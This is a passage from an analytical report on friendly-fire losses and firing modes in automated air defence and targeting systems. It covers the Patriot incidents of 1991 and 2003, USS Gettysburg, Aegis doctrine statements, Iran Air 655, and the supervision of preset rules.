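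The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging air and ground transport in wartime. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) quotes Army documents showing that the tape had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. The two dates are consistent if the tape took two days to reach the battery. The newspaper also reported that technicians had sent no alert to crews because they thought the problem was minor. GAO's account of the 21 February message contradicts this, although a warning with no number in it may have made little difference.

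Army investigators said publicly that the software was the most likely cause but that they would never know for certain. GAO, which checked the Army's analysis against the program's instructions, expressed no doubt that the software was the cause. Israel found the fault because its commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down without warning.

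A supervisor could have done very little at the moment of attack, because the power to authorise or stop a launch is useless when the system has no target. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, watched on a monitor as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base, and could see that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's settings failed in the opposite direction. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's role in that campaign was to defend against ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

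Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF interrogation, received no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard. The main public source is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement in force, so it mostly criticised choices that other people had made earlier.

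The first was the description of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software. Engineers had based it on the many types available worldwide, so it was broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. However, McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the Army stations Patriot units all over the world, so the software has to recognise many kinds of missile. A list confined to Iraq's known weapons would also have left crews exposed to any weapon that intelligence had missed. But a broad description, like a low alarm threshold, causes more false alarms, and this one was used by a battery close to the approach of a busy allied air base.

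IFF should have caught the mistake. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two IFF codes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but its crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board believed this might have made the codes harder to obtain. Without the suite, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the track as friendly.

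The Tornado also had a fault. Ground staff had tested its Mode 4 equipment before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft returning without IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew their equipment had failed. If the whole set had lost power, Mode 1 would presumably have failed too, and loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved this aircraft. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

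The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had also not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would fly. The Tornado followed those procedures, keeping to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while a land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's air defence units. Liaison officers worked between the two, but the board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

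According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because the crew could have waited for a few more radar sweeps if they had a minute, but hardly if they had ten seconds and believed a missile was coming at them.

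McCarthy concludes that the battery relied on a single means of identification, which failed. The software, the rules of engagement and the training all allowed the crew to treat the lack of an identification reply as a sign of a missile. According to the UK account, the crew launched the Patriot missile themselves. Hawley blames both 2003 shootdowns largely on the Army's faith in automatic mode, but a rule requiring a person to authorise each launch would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because the crew would have relied on the same wrong label.

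### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired at anything. According to Hawley, they kept their batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. The computer could still detect and classify a missile and prepare an engagement, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have slowed the response to ballistic missiles, which were still the main threat.

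On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who controlled several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once.

There was no ballistic missile. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and this one's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be in the area. The pilot died. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. Hawley is the only source for the sequence of orders. The Defense Science Board's public summary confirms that Patriot misclassified an aircraft as a ballistic missile, but does not mention the launchers.

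The safeguard failed because two settings together determined the effect of the order:

| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, the semi-automatic and automatic modes look the same from outside, because neither produces a launch. They differ only once the launchers are ready. In semi-automatic mode, a person would still have had to decide whether to fire after the director's order, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order was the last human decision before launch. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

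No launcher fired while standby was in force, as commanders had intended. Their mistake was to use standby to compensate for automatic mode without changing the commands to match. "Ready" had been an instruction to prepare, but for a battery in automatic mode with a target on its screen, it was now an instruction to fire. An interlock could have returned the system to semi-automatic mode whenever its launchers left standby. That would have preserved the second look, but delayed the response to every real missile attack by some seconds.

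An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to end the engagement after the launch, because it judged that there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight, and thinks the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. The director's choice of words was certainly the last in a series of causes, but the director was using a safeguard less than two weeks old, and commanders had apparently not thought through the combination that made it dangerous.

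### What the Army knew before 2003

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. That share is less surprising given that friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one. In a third friendly-fire incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Army already knew about the weaknesses behind these losses. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the information never reached the training courses or the units' procedures. Everyone assumed, without testing it, that operators would make up for the system's errors. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled"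 that there had never been enough resolve and support to fix the problem permanently.

Hawley also had access to the Army's classified inquiry and quotes a few phrases from it. The investigators criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and judged the system "too lethal" for crews trained to so low a standard. Hawley traces these failings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Patriot had gained automation gradually over 25 years. The operator's job never visibly changed at any one point, so nobody redesigned the training or the command arrangements to suit the new job.

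Hawley has an interest in being proved right, since he had warned the Army in 1992. After the war, the Army's air defence school asked his laboratory to explain what had gone wrong. Readers cannot check his extracts against the classified reports. However, the RAF board and the Defense Science Board, which had no earlier warnings of their own to defend, reached much the same view of the training and the trust in software.

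### The case for Patriot's automatic defences

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors observed eight of the engagements well enough for the Board to count them as successes, and it considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

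The Board added some qualifications. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But they had a short range, and the coalition wanted to intercept them high up and over a wide area in case they carried chemical warheads, which made the crews' task harder. Nine engagements are also too few to establish a success rate for a larger or more sophisticated attack. Still, the Scud that Alpha Battery missed in 1991 killed 28 people, while the two shootdowns of 2003 killed three. If even one of the nine missiles had reached a crowded target, a system that fired less readily could easily have led to more deaths than it prevented.

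After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, overcorrected. It withdrew their authority to fire and required its own controllers to approve every shot. Hawley writes that the time available against a ballistic missile is often too short for this, and that the order in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so the restriction prevented further accidents without doing visible harm. Similar limits remained in place in 2017, when Hawley wrote.

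Even Hawley would keep the automatic mode. He argues that in a mass attack by ballistic missiles, operators who insist on checking each target will fall behind, and too little trust in the machine becomes as dangerous as too much. He criticizes the Army for bringing Safeguard's mode into Patriot without examining how different the two systems' surroundings were.

### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions, repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and improving the exchange of information between air defence systems. It found that commanders tended to assume these systems routinely shared data, when a battery could be "very much alone". In a passage that Hawley quotes from its full report, the Board also asked for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

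In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, since a test on the ground had proved insufficient. He also recommended modifying the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that work on these recommendations was under way.

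The US Army prepared new software to deal with many of the faults and tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters. The centre would take the decision to fire away from the two people in a battery's control van and give it to people with a fuller view of the air battle. This might add delay, so the Army had to find out whether the centre could act fast enough against a ballistic missile.

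The first results were discouraging. Hawley's team observed the operational test of the new software and found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so it is hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the unit's preparation. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than existing training prepared them for. The request to release the software nevertheless left out most of these problems.

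By 2017 Hawley saw some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. It had also added more checks to the decisions leading to a launch. Its instructors now used cases like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. But courses had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people on before they became fully proficient. When tests departed from the script, errors like those of 2003 still occurred.

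### Later friendly-fire losses

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another F/A-18. The carrier's group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen the previous evening, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the ship's crew expected.

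Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the findings of the Navy's investigation. As with the Tornado, the people relying on identification equipment did not know it had failed. The ship's IFF system had been faulty on and off for weeks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had come back about two hours before the shooting. Those on watch believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the ship's team took them for cruise missiles.

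Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. After the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, although someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

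The investigators held that the commanding officer's decision to fire was wrong on the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's statement, quoted by Janes, cites too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from the commander's own team, and poor cohesion across the group. These accounts do not list a preset firing rule among the causes. Software also played a part, through the IFF fault. According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that the fault affected other ships as well as cruisers, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's air defence system. The fault was in how the system handled identification data, whereas the RAF board criticised Patriot's broad missile description.

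The 2026 war with Iran has brought further losses, about which much less is public. Three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on 2 March, local time, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the US command for the Middle East, attributes the loss to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences, but the missiles may have come from a fighter rather than a ground battery. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report, which TWZ could not confirm, that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles as Iranian drones crossed into Kuwait. If a fighter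 was responsible, the case has little bearing on automatic firing modes in ground batteries.

On 4 December, a US aircraft brought down another US aircraft, an F-16, near the Strait of Hormuz. The F-16's pilot ejected and is in good condition. Central Command's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), does not explain how the other crew misidentified the jet, and a full investigation is under way. Toropin reports that on 6 December the Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department will now call such cases "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

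## Firing modes and what a supervising operator can correct

In most of the friendly-fire losses described so far, a person had the power to prevent the launch. That power is of little use when only seconds remain or when the display gives them no reason to doubt it. The US Navy's Aegis system provides evidence on both points. Its crews write some of the firing rules, and in 1988 one crew chose to shoot down an airliner while the computer displayed correct data about it.

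### Doctrine statements

An Aegis crew controls the system's automatic responses through doctrine statements, which are rules the crew enters in advance, each pairing a set of conditions with a response. "Doctrine" here means an instruction to a computer, not general teaching on how to fight, as it does in most military writing. The conditions may concern a track's position, speed, course, altitude or IFF reply. An invented example is a statement that tells the computer to engage a track if it is within 15 nautical miles, below 500 feet, closing at more than 500 knots and not identified as friendly. The computer responds in the same way to every track that meets the conditions.

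*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the main kinds of statement. The last column of the table adds what each one leaves to the crew.

| Statement | What the computer does | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| None active | Displays the track and its data | Identifies the track, decides and fires |
| IFF | Sends an IFF interrogation to tracks in a chosen area | Interprets the reply |
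| Identification | Labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile | Checks the label, decides and fires |
| Drop-track | Removes tracks that look like clutter from the display | Notices if a real object has disappeared |
| Auto SM (Standard Missile) | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Authorises each launch |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet its conditions | Stops the engagement if it is wrong |

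An Aegis crew can therefore automate some decisions and keep others manual. It could let the computer identify tracks and leave the firing to sailors, or keep nearly everything manual and let the computer fire only at fast, low objects close to the ship. Drop-track statements never cause the ship to fire, but they may be the hardest to supervise because operators can't correct a decision about a track that is no longer on the screen.

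Because the crew chooses the conditions, it can fit them to local air traffic and recent intelligence. Patriot's crews in 2003 could not adjust their software's broad description of an anti-radiation missile in this way. But a rule that a crew writes at sea may get less testing than one that engineers write ashore. In *Next Generation Combat Systems*, a set of proposals from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues (2005) suggested that crews adjust some rules in the field, while engineers at a base handle large sets of connected changes, which they had the means to check. Schmid and colleagues also expected commanders to change many settings after the first confirmed missile launch, so that the system would act more aggressively and with less confirmation from above.

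According to Schmid and colleagues, the supervisor of such a system needs a way to intervene and has to understand how the system will behave. They warn that even the question "what will the system do if I leave it alone" is hard to answer. Suppose one statement labels any track from a certain airfield as hostile if it fails to answer IFF, and another fires at hostile tracks within 15 miles. Each may look reasonable to the person who enters it. If both are active, the ship will fire at an airliner from that airfield that comes within 15 miles with a broken transponder. A supervisor who remembers only the second statement will think the computer fires only at confirmed enemies.

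### The time budget

The time a supervisor has to intervene is what remains after the other steps have taken their share:

time to decide = time to impact − time to detect and identify − time for the interceptor to arrive

A crew wants to hit an attacker some distance from the ship, so in practice the first term is the time until the attacker reaches the closest acceptable distance. The aircraft in the table below resembles the one in the 1988 case. It comes into view at 47 nautical miles, and the crew wants to hit it no closer than 8 miles. The two missiles are invented. Both come over the horizon at 15 miles, and the crew has to hit them before they are within 2 miles. The interceptor times are also assumptions.

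| Object | Speed (nautical miles a minute) | Time until the nearest acceptable point | Detect and identify | Interceptor's flight | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5.5 | 425 s | 180 s | 20 s | 225 s |
| Subsonic missile | 10 | 78 s | 20 s | 10 s | 48 s |
| Supersonic missile | 25 | 31 s | 20 s | 10 s | 1 s |

An operator's veto exists in name only when the time to decide is shorter than the quickest check that could change the operator's mind. Comparing two altitude readings might take ten seconds, and a radio warning with time for a reply perhaps thirty. The operator can do both several times against the aircraft, but has time for only one radio call and a reading or two against the subsonic missile. The operator has time for neither against the supersonic missile, and can only accept the computer's label or reject it without a reason. If the operator hesitates, the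 firing mode determines whether the ship fires, so the person who chose the mode has in effect made the decision.

Even with plenty of time, a veto can be nominal if every item on the display comes from the same mistaken rule. The time budget is also valid only if the supervisor pays attention to this track throughout, which was not true on USS Vincennes.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments on it from General George Crist, who headed the regional command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty could check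 the crew's memories against Aegis tapes, which recorded the flight and the operators' console actions second by second.

A small Iranian boat had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the ship had been shooting at a group of boats for about four minutes when the airliner took off at 06:47 GMT from an airfield that military aircraft also used. Aegis detected the airliner at 47 miles. Two minutes later the ship began sending radio warnings but got no answer. At about 06:50 an operator reported an IFF code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew labelled the track an F-14.

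When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the ship's crew told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, provided that they warned the aircraft first. At 20 miles Captain Will Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. About two minutes later, after hearing that the aircraft was diving towards the ship, Rogers gave the order and turned the firing key. Seven minutes and five seconds had passed since detection. People made the identification, agreed on the conditions for firing and decided to fire; Aegis did not launch the missiles by itself.

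| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing continuously, above 13,000 feet at the time of firing | Falling rapidly |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, which air traffic control had assigned | A military code associated with F-14s |
| Position | Inside its airway, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had pointed a separate IFF console at the area around Bandar Abbas and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner as it approached. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Crist thought it plausible that the console had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The console registered the code at most twice, early in the flight, and Aegis never recorded it from the airliner.

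Nobody has fully explained why an operator reported that the airliner was diving. The operator put the descent at 1,000 feet a mile, which at the airliner's speed is about 900 feet every ten seconds. The airliner was actually climbing, by an average of about 300 feet every ten seconds over the flight. The most useful check was to compare two altitude readings ten seconds apart, which would have exposed the mistake. There was time for it, because 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but passed on the report without looking. Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four minutes, but spent most of that time on the boats, which seemed the more urgent threat, and on a jammed gun.

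The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and this one was approaching from a military airfield without answering warnings. He mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Mistakes about the flight persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, which wrongly described the aircraft as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour.

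### What people had fixed before the airliner took off

Rogers followed the battle on large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Operators had to read it as a number on smaller displays, which did not indicate whether it was rising or falling. Crowe recommended adding such an indicator to the large screens.

Track numbering may have caused the false report of a dive. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) relays a naval officer's later reconstruction, in which the airliner first had the track number 4474. A nearby ship, USS Sides, was tracking the airliner as 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. The system then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked about 4474, they received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. This would explain why several people reported the same mistake, but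 Ding presents it only as possible. Another possible explanation is that an operator read the falling range as altitude.

The rules of engagement also made it harder to hold fire. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the Navy gave captains revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The published version of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation omits most of the text of these rules, but Crowe's account shows their effect. He argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An aircraft labelled "unidentified assumed hostile" had to prove that it was harmless, mainly by answering the radio.

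The crew had little information about civil flights. The task force first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 06:20 GMT on Sundays, but that Sunday it left 27 minutes late, so the crew could not match it to a listed departure. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous for an airliner. In early June a British Airways flight had turned on a US warship's order and come close to hitting another airliner.

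Even the time available to decide depended partly on an earlier choice. The Navy had sent an Aegis cruiser to the Strait of Hormuz because Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles there, which Crowe considered the most serious threat to shipping. The ship was so close to an airfield that it lost much of the warning time its long-range radar would otherwise have provided.

### Ding's argument about how the military buys software

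Ding, a political scientist, argues that accidents like this one begin with the way armed forces buy software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it try it only near the end. This makes accidents more likely because displays suit the specification better than the user; developers do not learn how crews will use the system, as with the Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours at Dhahran; and when operators find a fault, changing the design is too expensive.

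Ding's evidence on Vincennes comes partly from an interview with Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind, and in the 1970s he pressed RCA to display how fast a track's altitude was changing. Managers refused, partly for sound reasons. The screen had little room, operators might have too much to read, and the radar's beam was tall enough to make the calculation imprecise. But Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software specification with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours, and that its representatives had never operated such systems. Government auditors, relying mostly on interviews they held before the shootdown, found that Aegis crews in sea trials could often guess the direction, timing and type of the next simulated attack.

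Ding also includes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns because both operators and pilots already knew about most of the identification problems. Another of Ding's cases is the 2017 collision near Singapore, in which the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The destroyer's touch-screen controls let people at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The Navy's specialists in designing equipment for human use had no say in the system. When the Navy surveyed its crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

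The fourth case is a success. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, used repeated trials with users to develop the program that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several repairs within 12 hours while staff in the air operations centre told the team what they needed.

Operator error is the obvious alternative explanation for Vincennes. Crist favoured a version of it and issued a letter of censure to the air defence adviser for failing to check the altitude. Crowe opposed the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The adviser made a serious mistake, but that doesn't explain why three other people supported the report of a descent, unless they were repeating one another. A display that shows range and altitude only as numbers makes such a mistake more likely. Ding points out that the official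 report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

Other scholars focus on the organisation that uses the system. Research on "high reliability organisations", such as the crews of US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, attributes their safety to experience, respect for expertise and a habit of learning from failure. Vincennes was weak in some of these areas. Rogers had moved the ship's best air defence officer to a new post beside him, and an inexperienced officer took over the old post. Crist thought this had in effect removed a second check on the reports reaching the captain. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody followed this up. Ding replies that even an excellent crew might have struggled with these displays, and that by the time any crew could train on them it was too late to change the design.

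Ding argues that the best evidence for the theory would be an accident caused by a known fault that more training could not have remedied. Vincennes only partly meets this standard. The missing indicator was a known weakness, but a crew trained to read the altitude twice before reporting a trend could have worked around it. More training might also have helped the McCain's crew, who had received too little. Kabul shows that a team in close contact with its users can repair software quickly, but a scheduling program faces no enemy and cannot fire at anyone. Ding accepts that one 17-day operation proves little about long-term safety, and that continual revision may not suit nuclear command systems.

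The article also does not compare accident rates between systems built by different methods. Its evidence supports Ding's narrower claim that early design choices make operators and organisations more likely to fail. On Vincennes, the display made the error easy to commit, and the way the watch was arranged made it unlikely that anyone would catch it.

### Evidence on supervision

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode as a bias towards the system, and the way the Navy runs Aegis as a bias towards the human. The Navy has several sailors and officers take part in identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone, and teaches them that equipment such as IFF may fail. Both services have used their systems successfully for decades but have also had fatal accidents.

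But the Navy's approach also contains fixed rules. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual's rule from 1991, three years after Vincennes, that when time is short and the correct IFF reply has not arrived, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who follows this is carrying out a preset rule by hand. The Patriot crew made much the same inference about the Tornado in 2003.

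Vincennes is not a clear case of people overruling a machine either. According to Crowe's review, Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking and left that judgement to people, although Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew had accurate measurements but no computer identification to reject. Part of their error came from trusting a machine too much, because they accepted the military IFF code from the separate console and kept believing it when it did not reappear.

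The comparison cannot show which service's policy is safer, because the crews worked in different conditions. Patriot crews often face ballistic missiles, which leave very little time, while Aegis crews in 1988 were watching a busy civil airway. Kahn and colleagues also do not report how many tracks each service handled per mistake. They do show that the official mode is a poor guide to how much people contribute to the decision to fire. A person approved the launch in some of the Patriot incidents, and Kahn and colleagues quote Hawley's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect automatic.

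An experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gives some idea of who is most likely to trust a machine too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also varied with the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

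If the same pattern holds for weapon crews, a short course could leave them more trusting than no course, which would fit what investigators found about Patriot training. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of an approaching missile or a waiting commander. The researchers also measured people's knowledge of AI rather than assigning it at random, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The result is a reason to test crews at several stages of training, including when they first feel confident.

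### The case for deciding in calm

The strongest argument for preset rules is that people can examine them in peacetime. Before a patrol, lawyers can check a doctrine statement against the law of war, engineers can run it on recordings of past traffic, and commanders can argue about whether they would regret missing an attack more than firing by mistake. Afterwards it is clear who approved the rule, and they can change it. A crew under fire may also make worse decisions than the rule would produce, since stress does not affect the rule. Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress and expectation had led the operator to reject information that did not fit an attack.

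The Vincennes case supports this argument. Suppose the Navy had programmed Aegis to block a launch against any aircraft that was climbing inside a civil airway, sending an assigned civil code and emitting no military radar signals. The computer had correctly recorded that the airliner met these conditions, so the rule would have saved it. The rule would have needed an exception for an aircraft that attacked, and an enemy who learned of it could have imitated an airliner, a point Crowe made about airways and IFF codes. But a commander could have weighed that danger months ahead, using estimates of how often airliners and attackers used the route.

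A rule based on Rogers's stated intention would have done no better than the crew. He had announced that he intended to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not turn away. An automatic statement with those conditions would have fired about two minutes earlier than he did, at an aircraft with 290 people aboard. Calm deliberation in 1988 might not have produced the more cautious rule either. The Navy had revised its rules of engagement after Stark, when the main concern was a failure to fire. People who write rules in peacetime are free from the pressure of the moment, but they may still be reacting to the last disaster.

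Rules can also improve a human decision without replacing it. Crowe wanted a more formal process for labelling targets where airliners were present. He also recommended that a senior air defence officer confirm or reject any important report, such as a falling altitude, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. This confirmation would have taken about ten seconds on Vincennes. It would take longer than the crew had against the supersonic missile in the time budget, so a ship would need to exempt such targets in advance.

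Airliners offer a partial comparison. Kahn and colleagues explain that Airbus builds in limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing lets pilots override its limits in an emergency. Both makers have good safety records, which suggests that preset limits and human authority can each work if designers apply them consistently and pilots understand them. Neither maker has to allow for an enemy who studies the limits and tries to exploit them.

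The case for preset rules is strongest when there is almost no time to decide. A captain facing supersonic missiles can activate an Auto-Special statement or leave it off, but leaving it off means accepting in advance that some missiles will get through. The risk to an airliner has to be weighed against the risk to the ship before a missile appears. The people who write the statement can reduce the danger to airliners by limiting it to speeds and altitudes at which no airliner flies.

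## Target lists and casualty limits prepared before the strike

An air defence crew has to wait for something to appear on its radar, while a force that plans to attack fixed sites can choose them months or years ahead. This removes most of the time pressure that the crew of the Vincennes faced. But the officer who approves such a strike relies mainly on a description of the target that other people wrote, possibly years earlier.

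### How a target passes from a database to a strike

The basic record is the target folder, which contains a place's coordinates and function, images of it, and the reason it is a lawful target. A no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals and schools. It protects only the places entered on it, so a barracks that becomes a school stays unprotected until someone updates the record.

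US forces call a site chosen in advance a deliberate target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the usual procedure, drawing on former military leaders. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine the entries. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally have software analyse images of the site more closely.

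Software can match records from different sources to the same building, or rank people and places by how closely they resemble known targets. Staff then estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and compare the estimate with a limit a senior commander has set. Finally, a person approves or rejects the strike, so the process is semi-automatic.

The table follows an invented example, a naval storehouse that became a clinic eight years ago while its database entry stayed the same.

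| Step | What people or software check | What happens to the out-of-date entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target folder | Does the site have a military use? | The folder still describes a storehouse |
| No-strike list | Is the site on the list of protected places? | Nobody has added the clinic, so the search finds nothing |
| Matching or ranking software | Do the records agree, and how important is the site? | The software copies the label and may rank the site highly |
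| Casualty estimate | How many civilians are likely to be there? | Staff assume the few people who would be in a storehouse |
| Casualty limit | Is the estimate below the limit? | The strike passes easily |
| Approval | Are the earlier steps complete? | The officer sees a lawful target and a low estimate |

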